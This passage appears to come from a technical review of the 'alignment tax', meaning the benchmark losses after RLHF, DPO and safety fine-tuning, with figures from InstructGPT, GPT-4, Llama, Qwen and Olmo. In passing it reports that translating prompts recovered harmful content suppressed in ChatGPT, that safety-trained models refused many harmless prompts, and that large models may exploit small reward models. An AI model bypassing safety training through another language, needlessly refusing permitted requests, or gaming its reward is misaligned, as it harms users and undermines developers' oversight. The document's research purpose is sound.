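| SQuAD v2, no examples | −6.60 | −11.24 | −20.62 |
| French to English, 15 examples | −9.72 | −5.53 | −13.35 |
| DROP, 4 example passages | −3.82 | −2.97 | −7.49 |

The largest model lost the most on all three tests. It was more than three times the size of Anthropic's largest model, so size alone did not prevent these losses. On SQuAD, the 1.3B model scored 8.5 points higher after PPO than the SFT model of the same size.

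The two projects differed in several other ways.

| | InstructGPT, plain PPO | Bai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning before PPO | SFT on human demonstrations | Context distillation |
| Largest reward model | 6B | 52B |
| Aim of the preference data | Mainly helpfulness | Helpfulness and harmlessness |
| Strength of the KL penalty, $\beta$ | 0.02 | 0.001 |

The KL penalty probably doesn't explain Anthropic's better result. Anthropic's penalty was so weak that the team thought it might be unnecessary, and a weak penalty should, if anything, make losses of ability more likely. The two values of $\beta$ aren't strictly comparable, because reward scales can differ between projects.

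The reward model is a more plausible cause of lower benchmark scores. OpenAI trained every size of InstructGPT against a 6B reward model. Bai and colleagues found that models trained against small reward models eventually scored poorly on a 52B reward model. A 175B model might be especially good at finding answers that a much smaller reward model scores too highly, but neither team tested whether this lowers benchmark scores.

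The choice of tests explains much of the remaining difference. Anthropic's list includes no translation and nothing like SQuAD or DROP, where OpenAI saw its biggest losses, so the alignment bonus doesn't contradict those losses. HellaSwag is the only test of general ability that both teams ran. Anthropic's large models improved on it, while OpenAI's 175B model fell from 78.1% to 74.3%. Most of that drop had already appeared after SFT, a stage that Anthropic skipped, when the score was 75.3%. With examples in the prompt, the PPO model scored higher than the SFT model, 75.9% against 74.1%.

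### A small model tracked through training

In work released in 2023 and published in 2024, Lin and colleagues compared OpenLLaMA-3B after training with its own starting checkpoint, which avoided InstructGPT's problem with mismatched checkpoints. They used Anthropic's preference data and rejection sampling fine-tuning, a simpler method than PPO. In each of ten rounds, the model generated 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picked the best answer to each prompt, and the team fine-tuned the model on those answers.

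As the reward rose, the model's scores for reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP) and for translation from French kept falling. Its score for common sense, measured with ARC and two similar multiple-choice sets, first rose and then fell. The losses in reading and translation match InstructGPT's, even though this model was nearly 60 times smaller and learned from different preferences with a different algorithm. The InstructGPT result is therefore much less likely to be peculiar to one project.

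Because common sense rose and then fell, a single before-and-after comparison can show either a bonus or a tax, depending on when training stops. Ouyang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained a 1.3B model for twice as long as usual, this time with pre-training text mixed in. Its SQuAD and DROP scores started above GPT-3's and finished slightly below. The checkpoint with the highest reward may therefore do worse on other tasks than an earlier one, which is a reason to keep several checkpoints and test them all.

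Lin and colleagues used a 3B model and later a 7B one, both below Anthropic's dividing line of about 10B, so their results can't settle the argument about size. Small models are also harder to train. When the team tried PPO with a KL penalty below 0.05, the 3B model collapsed before reaching its best reward, typically with sudden refusals and unfinished sentences. Bai and colleagues also had trouble keeping small models stable. Some of the tax reported for small models may therefore come from unstable training, which a developer can fix, rather than from too little capacity for both old and new abilities.

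### GPT-4's exam results

OpenAI made a similar comparison for a much stronger model in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It gave the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams to GPT-4 before and after RLHF. The average score was 73.7% before and 74.0% after, and OpenAI concluded that RLHF did not significantly affect the base model's capability. (It did worsen GPT-4's calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right.)

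Scores on individual exams changed much more than the average. GPT-4's score on the LSAT, the American law school admission test, rose from 67.0% to 72.0%. Its SAT maths score fell from 91.4% to 86.2%, and its score on the Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment Program, a set of practice questions for doctors, fell from 77.9% to 74.7%.

Changes of this size could easily be noise. OpenAI ran each final exam once, with some randomness in how the model wrote its explanations. The SAT maths section had 58 questions at the time, so a fall of 5.2 points means the model got 50 right instead of 53. If the two versions of GPT-4 disagreed on 10% of the medical questions, as in the worked example earlier, it would take about 370 questions for a fall of 3.2 points to be statistically detectable. This fall is weak evidence of a small loss of medical knowledge, and the steady average across all the exams does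 little to rule out such a loss.

OpenAI put worked answers from a similar exam before each question, which shows a base model what to do. With examples in the prompt, Anthropic's large models scored about the same before and after preference optimisation. Both results suggest that much of the improvement people see in everyday use comes from models understanding requests better, since it largely disappears once examples make the request clear.

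### The case for a negative tax

Some alignment researchers go further and argue that RLHF has a negative tax, meaning that it makes models more capable as well as safer. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, an online essay from around September 2024, uses RLHF as its main example. It first notes that RLHF makes the outputs of leading models less toxic and dangerous. The major AI companies have all adopted RLHF, including some that seem to care little about safety, because, the essay argues, a company can't compete without it. The essay also cites Anthropic's alignment bonus and points out that GPT-4 is far more useful than its base model.

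The essay's point about usefulness is hard to dispute, since OpenAI's labelers preferred the answers of the 175B InstructGPT to those of the 175B GPT-3 85% of the time, and preferred even the 1.3B InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3. These figures are for the version with pre-training text mixed in, but labelers rated the plain PPO version, which lost 20 points on SQuAD, about as highly. A model can therefore become much more useful to most customers while getting considerably worse at particular tasks. The alignment tax as defined here is the loss on those tasks, whether or not the model has become more useful.

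By that stricter definition, the four cases don't support a general negative tax. GPT-4's average rose by 0.3 points, effectively nothing. Anthropic's large models gained only when the prompt had no examples. InstructGPT and OpenLLaMA-3B got worse at reading and translation. Companies' enthusiasm for RLHF is also poor evidence about abilities that few customers use. Ouyang and colleagues estimated that classification and question answering made up only about 18% of customers' requests, so a model could get worse at such tasks and still be a better product.

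One reader of the essay argued in the comments that a company pays a tax whenever it spends money on alignment despite having a cheaper way to improve its model. That is reasonable in principle but doesn't fit InstructGPT well. Training the 175B version with PPO and pre-training text took about 1.6% of the computation used to train GPT-3, and it did more to please customers than making the model 100 times larger.

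Another commenter argued that models trained to be both helpful and harmless should be compared with models trained only to be helpful. People who judge answers usually reward both qualities together, so a gain over the base model doesn't show that training for harmlessness caused no loss. Bai and colleagues had trained helpful-only models, and crowdworkers who judged helpfulness alone preferred them to the ones trained for both. Some of the difference came from how the team had collected its data. The models learned from it what to avoid, but rarely how to handle a difficult request well. Earlier in the project, many of the models recommended therapy or professional help whenever users expressed any displeasure.

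## Losses reported for direct preference training and for safety training

In recent studies, the measured effects of preference optimisation, mostly with DPO, range from a loss of 30 points on one task to an average gain of almost two points. The loss seems to depend on the starting model, the amount of training and how closely a test resembles the preference data. Researchers have also reported a "safety tax" on models that reason at length before answering, but much of that loss comes from SFT on refusals rather than preference optimisation.

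### The same pairs, two different losses

Kim and colleagues used DPO to train two models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 42,537 pairs from the harmlessness part of the preference data that Bai and colleagues collected in 2022. They trained each model for three passes over the pairs, with $\beta = 0.1$ and no weights frozen. They then gave the models five tests, including IFEval, which checks whether an answer obeys instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit.

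| Test | Llama before | Llama after | Change | Qwen before | Qwen after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.78 | 65.66 | −3.12 | 73.49 | 73.00 | −0.49 |
| ARC-Challenge | 83.62 | 79.86 | −3.76 | 89.51 | 88.74 | −0.77 |
| HumanEval | 66.46 | 60.98 | −5.48 | 84.15 | 84.15 | 0.00 |
| IFEval | 80.55 | 74.12 | −6.43 | 76.37 | 73.53 | −2.84 |
| GSM8K | 84.91 | 76.57 | −8.34 | 84.08 | 80.74 | −3.34 |
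| Mean | 76.86 | 71.44 | −5.42 | 81.52 | 80.03 | −1.49 |

Llama's tax was more than three times Qwen's, although the two models learned the preferences about equally well. The share of held-out pairs ranked correctly rose by 8.67 points for Llama and 8.06 for Qwen. Both ended only slightly above 50%, so Llama lost a good deal of arithmetic ability for a fairly modest gain. Llama also lost more on the helpfulness part of the data (5.35 points, against 2.31 for Qwen), so its larger loss isn't specific to the harmlessness data.

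Some of these changes are small in absolute terms. Llama solved nine fewer of HumanEval's 164 problems. The fall on GSM8K is 110 questions out of 1,319, too many for the choice of questions to explain. But there is only one training run for each setting, and another run might have narrowed or widened the gap between the models.

Nobody has established why Llama lost more. Meta and Alibaba had already tuned these models on preferences, so the experiment measures the effect of a second round of preference training, based on choices between answers that a much older model wrote. Many of the chosen answers may be worse than Llama's own, and a developer with newer pairs might see a smaller loss.

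The amount of training also mattered. When Kim and colleagues trained Llama on a random 5% of the harmlessness pairs, it lost only 1.08 points and still achieved 7.00 of the 8.67 points of alignment gain. Qwen's tax also halved, to 0.70 points, but it achieved less than half of its alignment gain.

### Thirty points on one task

Five broad benchmarks can easily miss a severe loss on a narrow task. Yuan found such a loss in Qwen3.5-4B, a small Alibaba model. The eight training runs differed only in the random seed, and Yuan fixed the analysis plan before six of them. The training used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, here 0.034% of the model's total.

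The training data consisted of 549 synthetic pairs. In 378 of them, the chosen answer was a detailed analysis of about 200 words, and the rejected one was a shorter version without the numbers, dates and section references. In the other 171, the rejected answer called the wrong software tool. Yuan used a variant of DPO that averages log-probability over the tokens of an answer, so that length alone doesn't determine how the two answers compare. The variant also includes an SFT term that rewards the model for keeping the chosen answers probable.

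| Task (160 questions each) | Before | After, mean of 8 runs | Change | Equivalent within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract the company, section and date from a passage | 97.50 | 96.95 | −0.55 | Yes |
| Write a tool call in JSON, a format that software can read | 98.75 | 95.23 | −3.52 | Not shown |
| Route a query by giving it one of five labels | 93.75 | 63.59 | −30.16 | No |

Routing got worse in every run, by 17 to 45 points. The results for the six new seeds alone are nearly the same, with a mean loss of 32.5 points on routing. More than a quarter of the average loss appeared in the first 20 of the 180 training steps.

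The model made two kinds of routing error. Sometimes it gave a label outside the five allowed, such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2. These errors peaked at 19.6% of answers partway through training and fell to 10.6% by the end. Other times it chose a valid label that was wrong for the query, and the share of these errors kept rising, from 14.8% after 20 steps to 25.8%. A more lenient scoring rule improved the extraction results, but it wouldn't help with valid labels that were wrong for the query.

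Yuan notes that most of the pairs rewarded long prose, while routing needs an answer of a few words. That would explain why routing suffered most. But extraction also needs short, rigid output, and the model kept its extraction ability, possibly because the material was familiar. Three tasks are too few to separate these explanations.

Yuan also tracked the reward margin, the number inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss, which was 0.7 in the warfarin example. It rose to about 7. More than 96% of that came from making rejected answers less likely, while the chosen answers ended about as probable as they had started. With $\beta = 0.5$, a margin of 7 means that each token of a rejected answer became, on average, about a million times less probable. The experiment can't establish whether this caused the routing errors, because every part of the objective changes the same weights and Yuan did no run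 without the SFT term, which was there to hold the chosen answers in place.

The study covers one small model, preference pairs that are easy to tell apart and three tasks about company filings, which is not enough reason to expect a 30-point loss elsewhere. But a clinic that uses a model to sort patients' messages by urgency depends on the same kind of short label, and none of the usual benchmarks would detect such a loss.

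### Choosing a model by its margin

Pollanen (2026) argues in *The Viscosity of Logic* that choosing the tuned version of a model with the largest preference margin can select a less capable model. Pollanen applied DPO to three base models with 7 billion weights each, using 13 values of $\beta$ from 0.0005 to 0.1. Every run took 200 steps of four pairs. Pollanen then scored the models on 14 short test items by comparing the log-probabilities of right and wrong answers. A positive score means the model favoured the right answer.

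In LLaMA-2-7B, the preference margin and the logic score had a correlation of −0.91 across the 13 settings, so versions with larger margins tended to have lower logic scores. However, the logic score comes from just three questions. A correlation also does not measure how much the score changed, and Pollanen describes this model's logic results as flat. At $\beta = 0.01$ the score was −0.95, so the model favoured wrong answers by a wide margin anyway. In Mistral-7B, the same correlation was +0.27.

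Pollanen's second example is that Mistral's GSM8K score peaked at $\beta = 0.02$, where he describes its logic scores as "strongly negative". However, the published logic value there is −0.02, practically a tie between right and wrong answers, and the best value in the sweep was +0.16. Scores also varied widely between questions. At $\beta = 0.01$, Mistral's average of +0.04 combines +2.38 on one syllogism with −0.62 on another and −1.62 on a question about ordering.

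The study's reading of $\beta$ is also questionable. Pollanen treats a larger $\beta$ as stronger pressure from the preferences, but in the DPO formula a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its reference model. Kim and colleagues found that raising $\beta$ generally protected other abilities. Part of the correlation may be an artefact of arithmetic, because DPO software usually reports the margin multiplied by $\beta$, which can grow with $\beta$ even if the model has moved less from its reference.

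Pollanen also tested whether damage persists. Five Mistral runs trained at $\beta = 0.01$ had a mean logic score of +0.29, while five trained first at 0.02 and then at 0.01 had a mean of −0.12. Pollanen concludes that the higher setting did lasting harm, but the second group also had twice as much training, which could explain the difference just as well.

The advice not to trust the margin is sound, and Yuan's results support it better than the correlation does. In those runs the margin climbed steadily while routing accuracy fell to 58.7% and then recovered slightly, so a developer watching only the margin would have missed the drop.

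### Stage-by-stage scores in open releases

A few developers publish scores for each stage of training, so readers can see the effect of DPO when a well-resourced team sets it up carefully. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on models from the Allen Institute for AI, is the most useful example. It gives results for two reasoning models, with 7 and 32 billion weights, after SFT, after DPO and after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Some of the score changes between SFT and DPO are shown below.

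| Test | What it covers | 32B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | +6.1 | +7.3 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | +4.5 | +5.1 |
| PopQA | Short factual questions, many on obscure subjects | +3.9 | +3.9 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | +1.9 | +2.8 |
| MMLU | Exam questions | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| IFBench | Precise instructions | −2.6 | −1.7 |
| IFEval | Precise instructions | −3.3 | −2.0 |
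| Mean of 15 tests | | +1.6 | +1.9 |

The mean leaves out the report's tests of chat quality and safety, which are close to what preference optimisation usually aims for.

For each of 200,000 prompts, the team took the chosen answer from a Qwen model with 32 billion weights and the rejected one from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion, so no person chose between them. They found that more SFT on the large model's answers made Olmo worse, but that Olmo still learned from the contrast between good and bad answers. They made only one pass through the data, tried several learning rates and dataset sizes, and found that stopping early was important. Kim and colleagues made three passes through all their pairs, which may partly explain their larger losses.

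Probably not all of the gain is an alignment bonus. About 19,000 of the prompts were on mathematics and 23,000 on programming, so the tests in those subjects cover material similar to the preference data. The team also used its own benchmarks to pick the best checkpoint, which tends to inflate the result. The score on MMLU, which tests much broader knowledge, didn't change.

The losses in instruction following are probably real. Scores on both tests fell at both sizes, and by more than the usual variation between runs (a standard deviation of about 0.9 points on IFEval). Kim and colleagues' two models also lost more on IFEval than on MMLU, whichever part of the data they were trained on. Together with the routing errors, these results suggest that following an exact format is one of the abilities DPO damages most often.

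The final stage of Olmo's training reversed part of this pattern. It used a form of GRPO with no KL penalty and rewarded mainly answers that a program could check. The 32B model's IFEval score rose from 80.6 to 89.0. PopQA tests recall of obscure facts, comparable to a rare drug interaction, and the model's score on it fell from 37.0 to 31.9, below its score after SFT. With longer training it fell to 30.9. PopQA scores barely vary between runs, so this is a real loss of factual recall, even though the model improved on most other tests.

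*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the previous generation, also breaks its results down by training stage. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which have the most capable models, publish benchmark scores and safety tests for finished models, but generally not for the checkpoints just before and after preference optimisation. OpenAI's exam results for GPT-4 in 2023 were an exception.

Outside researchers can't supply the missing measurements for closed models because they would need the weights, which is why Kim and colleagues excluded those models. Meta and Alibaba have released the weights of many base models along with the finished versions. Researchers can use these to measure the combined effect of all the tuning, but not the effect of the preference stage alone. Any figure for the alignment tax in today's leading models is therefore largely a guess based on smaller ones.

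### The "safety tax" on reasoning models

Reasoning models are trained to write out long working before they answer, which makes them much better at mathematics and science. This training often makes them less safe, so developers may follow it with more safety training. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured how much ability the model loses in that second step. They took s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on a 32B Qwen model, and fine-tuned it for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. One set of responses, DirectRefusal, had a fixed, very short piece of reasoning followed by a refusal. The other, SafeChain, had long reasoning.

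| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Mean | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered accuracy by 31 points, leaving the model worse at these tests than it was before its reasoning training. SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7 points and only halved the harmful answers. The AIME figures are based on only 30 problems, but scores also fell on the other two tests, which are larger.

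Huang and colleagues saw similar losses in two more reasoning models, which each dropped about 15 points on GPQA after DirectRefusal training. SafeChain training lowered the score of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek by only 1 point, perhaps because another DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain responses. It lowered the score of the third model, LIMO, by 8 points and did not make it safer.

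These results come from plain SFT rather than preference optimisation, with no rejected answers and no penalty for moving away from a reference model. The training data contained only harmful questions, so nothing in the training helped preserve the model's way of solving ordinary problems. The results are a warning about this crude kind of safety training, but they provide little evidence about how much ability the same model would lose under DPO or RLHF.

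The literature often blurs this distinction. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) uses "safety tax" and "alignment tax" as synonyms for the general performance that safety fine-tuning "will inevitably sacrifice".

Later measurements don't support "inevitably". In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) applied DirectRefusal to seven smaller models, four from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and three that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its R1 model. They averaged scores on four tests of mathematics and science, and counted how often each model refused harmless prompts from XSTest that sound dangerous.

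| Model | Reasoning before | Reasoning after | Safe prompts refused before (%) | Refused after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 44.95 | 40.62 | 5.2 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 64.87 | 63.98 | 1.2 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.47 | 74.29 | 0.8 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.08 | 77.98 | 0.4 | 37.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 53.77 | 52.87 | 0.0 | 8.4 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 69.18 | 67.64 | 1.2 | 43.6 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 67.68 | 62.94 | 0.4 | 50.0 |

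The worst loss of reasoning here is under 5 points, compared with 31 for s1.1-32B. Lee and colleagues used LoRA in every experiment, while Huang and colleagues changed all the weights, which probably explains much of the difference. The choice of models may also matter, since s1.1-32B had learned to reason from a very small set of examples and its new skill may have been easy to overwrite. This can't fully explain the gap, because the DeepSeek model in the earlier study also lost 15 points on GPQA.

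The apparent gain for Qwen3-8B may not reflect better reasoning. It comes almost entirely from GPQA, where the score rose by 8.7 points. All six safety methods in the study raised this model's GPQA score by at least 7 points, despite using different training data. The original model may have been losing marks there for another reason, such as the form of its answers.

For a medical model, the refusals are the more worrying result, because someone who asks how many paracetamol tablets are dangerous may have a child who has just swallowed some. Qwen3-4B began refusing a third of safe prompts while its reasoning score barely fell, so a mathematics test would not have revealed the problem.

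Longer safety reasoning also does not always protect a model better. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work in which shorter reasoning gave a better balance between safety and ability. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the two smallest Qwen3 models lost more reasoning ability with SafeChain than with DirectRefusal.

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the alignment tax as the fall in reasoning performance after safety training, and counts any gain as zero. That is reasonable for one model but misleading in an average, because it slightly inflates the tax. Across the seven models in the table, the mean change is a loss of 1.5 points, but the mean tax is 1.8 points if Qwen3-8B's gain counts as zero.

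Lee and colleagues also trained Qwen3-0.6B with GRPO, using an automatic safety classifier to score the answers. This is closer to RLHF, although it involved no human preferences. The average of the model's rates of harmful answers and needless refusals fell from 48.2% to 37.0%, and its reasoning score rose slightly, from 45.0 to 45.7. DirectRefusal had lowered that average only to 43.9% and had cut the same model's reasoning score to 40.6. The comparison covers only one small model, but it suggests that much of the safety tax comes from the way developers teach refusal, and that a model can become safer without losing reasoning ability.

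## Why abilities fall: overwritten, suppressed or hidden by a change of format

A model that warned about taking warfarin with ibuprofen before preference optimisation may fail the same question afterwards for one of three reasons. Training may have overwritten the fact, so that the weights no longer hold it. Training may have suppressed the fact, so that the weights still hold it but the question no longer brings it up. Or the model may still give the right warning, but in a format that the marking program rejects. The score falls equally in each case, but the remedy differs. A developer has to teach an overwritten fact again. A different prompt or better preference data may bring back a suppressed fact, and a format problem may need only a better test.

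Researchers can describe in some detail how DPO moves probability from one answer to another, but they have rarely checked whether a loss on a benchmark occurs because an ability was overwritten, suppressed or hidden by a change of format.

### Telling the explanations apart

| Explanation | Sign that supports it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Overwritten | The answer doesn't return with new wording, worked examples or brief retraining on related questions | The testers may not have found the right prompt |
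| Suppressed | The answer does return, or a probe can read it from the model's internal states | Retraining may teach the answer afresh, and a probe may find information that the model never uses |
| Hidden by format | A more lenient marking rule accepts the answer | A loose rule may also accept wrong answers |

Marking the same answers again is the test that takes the least work. It removed almost all of the apparent loss in Yuan's extraction task, where the model had begun writing "1" for "Item 1". This format change was also largely temporary, affecting an average of 37% of answers partway through training and 9% at the end.

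Worked examples in the prompt show a model what the task is. For InstructGPT, SFT lowered the score on DROP by almost 12 points without examples and not at all with them, so most of that loss was probably a failure to recognise the task. The PPO step lowered the score on SQuAD by 14 points with or without examples. A few examples weren't enough to bring that ability back, though this doesn't prove that PPO overwrote it.

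Brief retraining is a stronger test if the training examples leave out the questions the model can no longer answer. For example, the tester could retrain the model on fifty other drug interactions and then ask about warfarin. If the model gives the warning again, the knowledge was probably still in its weights. The tester could also give the same retraining to a second model that never had the knowledge, to measure how often a model can guess the answer from the other examples.

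A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal states, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, used probes on two Qwen models that had become less safe after SFT on 10,000 harmless reasoning examples. The smaller model went from fulfilling 10% of harmful requests to 20%, and the larger one from 13% to 25%. One probe could still distinguish harmful from harmless requests with 98% accuracy, but another, which predicted whether the model would refuse, did no better after training than always guessing the more common outcome. The models apparently still detected harmful requests, but this no longer reliably led to a refusal.

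That experiment concerns safety lost through SFT, and Zhu and colleagues didn't find the effect in the other model families or the larger Qwen model they tried. The method would still suit drug knowledge, as a tester could train a probe on some pairs of interacting drugs and check whether it detects others.

### Forgetting as a misjudged task

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) argued in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* that some forgetting happens because the model misidentifies the task. On their account, a model in effect infers the kind of task from the prompt, and fine-tuning biases that inference towards the tasks in the new data. The old ability remains, but the model applies it less often.

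Conjugate prompting tests whether fine-tuning has suppressed an ability rather than erased it, by rewriting prompts to look less like the fine-tuning data while still requiring the same ability. Most fine-tuning data are in English, so translating a prompt into another language makes it look less like them. Translation recovered some of the ability to learn from examples in the prompt, which instruction tuning had reduced. It also recovered harmful content that safety training had suppressed in ChatGPT.

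A tester could ask the warfarin question in Spanish. If the model warns of bleeding in Spanish but not in English, the fact is still in the weights. A wrong answer in both languages would be less informative, because the model may be weaker in Spanish.

The evidence doesn't support a clean split in which catastrophic forgetting destroys an ability and the alignment tax only suppresses it. Kotha and colleagues recovered abilities that had seemed forgotten, so forgetting can itself be suppression. Preference optimisation could also overwrite knowledge, since it changes the weights that hold it. Kim and colleagues treat the tax as a form of catastrophic forgetting. Sun, Zhang and colleagues also study it as forgetting, caused by updates that interfere with earlier abilities, but they don't claim that this accounts for all of the loss. Testing whether a particular ability can be recovered is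 more informative than classifying its loss as forgetting or alignment tax.

### What one step of DPO does

Training lowers the DPO loss by changing the weights in small steps. The direction of each step comes from the gradient, written $\nabla_\theta$, which gives the change in weights that would raise a quantity fastest. For DPO the step follows

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(-\beta(\Delta_w-\Delta_l)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \Delta_w - \nabla_\theta \Delta_l\big)\Big]$$

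$\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ are the changes in the two answers' log-probabilities since training began. The factor with $\sigma$ is the pair's weight in the update. At the start, both changes are zero and the weight is 0.5. In the earlier warfarin example, with a gap of 7 and $\beta = 0.1$, the weight has fallen to $\sigma(-0.7)$, about 0.33. Once $\beta$ times the gap reaches 7, the weight is below 0.001 and the pair has almost no influence.

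Every pair starts at 0.5, even those that the reference model already ranks correctly, and training on those pairs changes the model without teaching it much. When the reference model strongly ranks a pair the wrong way, reversing that ranking takes a large change. Kim and colleagues sorted pairs by the strength of the reference model's existing preference and trained on each group separately. For the same alignment gain of 3.33 points, the tax was 0.08 points for the lowest-risk group by this measure and 0.84 points for a higher-risk group.

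The last bracket contains two terms, one that raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and one that lowers that of the rejected answer. Each log-probability is a sum over tokens, so a long answer usually produces a larger gradient than a short one. Both terms change weights that the model also uses for every other prompt, so training on a pair of answers about painkillers can change an answer about insulin.

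### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

The warfarin example showed that DPO can reduce its loss while both answers become less probable. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement and finds that it depends heavily on how similar the model's internal representations of the two answers are.

A simplified calculation shows why. A model's internal state is a list of numbers, and each token has a list of the same length. To score a possible next token, the model multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Suppose each list has only two numbers, the first for how negative a word is and the second for how plain it is, and that the words' lists stay fixed during training. Let "No" be (2, 1), "Never" (3, 0) and "Yes" (−2, 1). Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the internal state in the direction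 of their difference, (−1, 1).

| Word | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (2 × −1) + (1 × 1) = −1 | 90% | 45% |
| Never (rejected) | (3 × −1) + (0 × 1) = −3 | 8% | 0.5% |
| Yes | (−2 × −1) + (1 × 1) = +3 | 2% | 54.5% |

"No" is now about 83 times as probable as "Never", up from 11 times, so the DPO loss has fallen. But the model's most likely answer is now "Yes". "No" and "Never" are both negative, so subtracting one from the other leaves a direction that points away from negativity.

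Razin and colleagues saw much the same in real models. They trained each model with DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers, and repeated this for ten prompts. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell on average from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of it went to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes".

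They then tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, and a refusal always counted as better than compliance. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so a reward model chose which to prefer. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training the models to prefer one refusal over a very similar one had shifted probability from refusals to compliant answers.

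A medical preference set could have the same problem. If a doctor chooses between two sound warnings about warfarin on the basis of tone, DPO makes a correct warning less likely. A simple check for similar wording may not find such pairs. In Razin and colleagues' tests, the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other didn't predict displacement, but a measure based on the model's internal states correctly ranked groups of pairs by how much displacement they caused.

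### The squeezing effect

When training lowers the probability of one option at a given point in the text, it also affects answers that nobody marked. Every other option's score rises in proportion to the probability it already has, so options that were already likely gain the most.

This example treats each of four possible replies to a question about a rare drug interaction as a single option. When training pushes one reply down with a step size of 2, that reply's score falls by 2 × (1 − its probability), and each other reply's score rises by 2 × its own probability. For example, another reply with a probability of 60% gains 2 × 0.60 = 1.2.

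| Reply | Before | After pushing down "Yes, it's safe" | After pushing down "Ask your pharmacist" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask your pharmacist | 60.0% | 78.6% | 31.4% |
| Avoid this combination | 25.0% | 16.3% | 48.0% |
| Take them at different times | 10.0% | 4.8% | 14.2% |
| Yes, it's safe | 5.0% | 0.3% | 6.4% |

Pushing down the dangerous reply nearly eliminates it, as intended. But the specific warning also falls, from 25% to 16%, while the vague reply that the model already favoured gains 18.6 points. Only about a quarter of that gain comes from the dangerous reply.

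If the chosen and rejected answers differed only at this one point, the push up on the chosen answer would exactly cancel the side effect on unmarked replies. But real answers usually diverge early, and from then on nothing directly offsets the push down, because it acts at points in the text that the chosen answer never reaches.

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, named this the squeezing effect. They use it to explain why running DPO for too long on answers from another source makes even the desired answers less likely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) also links it to models that repeat themselves. The effect is worst when the model was very unlikely to write the rejected answer, according to *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that handle images as well as text. In such cases, the weight in the gradient of the pair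 of preferred and rejected answers should shrink, but often not by enough.

*Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) recommends that developers watch for this during training by tracking the entropy of the ten most probable tokens, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability across them. If entropy falls while the preferred answers are losing probability, other tokens are probably taking over. In the table, entropy falls from 1.49 to 0.93 bits when training pushes down the dangerous reply. The paper also warns of a fall in the total probability of the top ten tokens, which makes the output more random.

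Shi and colleagues trained two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. Models that assigned a higher probability to the preferred answers generally recalled facts better. But a slightly lower probability led to more varied answers, which a reward model tended to rate more highly on open-ended prompts. The checkpoint that users would like best may therefore not be the one that recalls the most drug facts.

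Displacement and squeezing are well-supported explanations of what happens to answers on the training prompts, but their role in the alignment tax, which concerns other tasks, is less certain. A model can lose an ability even if its preferred answers don't become less probable. In Yuan's runs, routing got much worse although the chosen answers stayed about as probable as before and only the rejected ones became much less probable.

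Yuan also measured how probable the correct answers to the test questions were, with the model's original weights at 16-bit precision.

| Task | Fall in probability per token of the correct answer | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 14% | 0.6 |
| Tool calls | 65% | 3.5 |
| Routing | 77% | 30.2 |

The correct answers lost nearly as much probability in tool calls as in routing, but tool-call accuracy barely fell. Tests at temperature zero can miss this kind of weakening, so an ability may decline for some time before a benchmark shows it. The size of the gap between the losses in probability and accuracy is uncertain because Yuan measured accuracy with 4-bit weights, and the correct tool calls seem to have lost much less probability at that precision.

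### The geometric account

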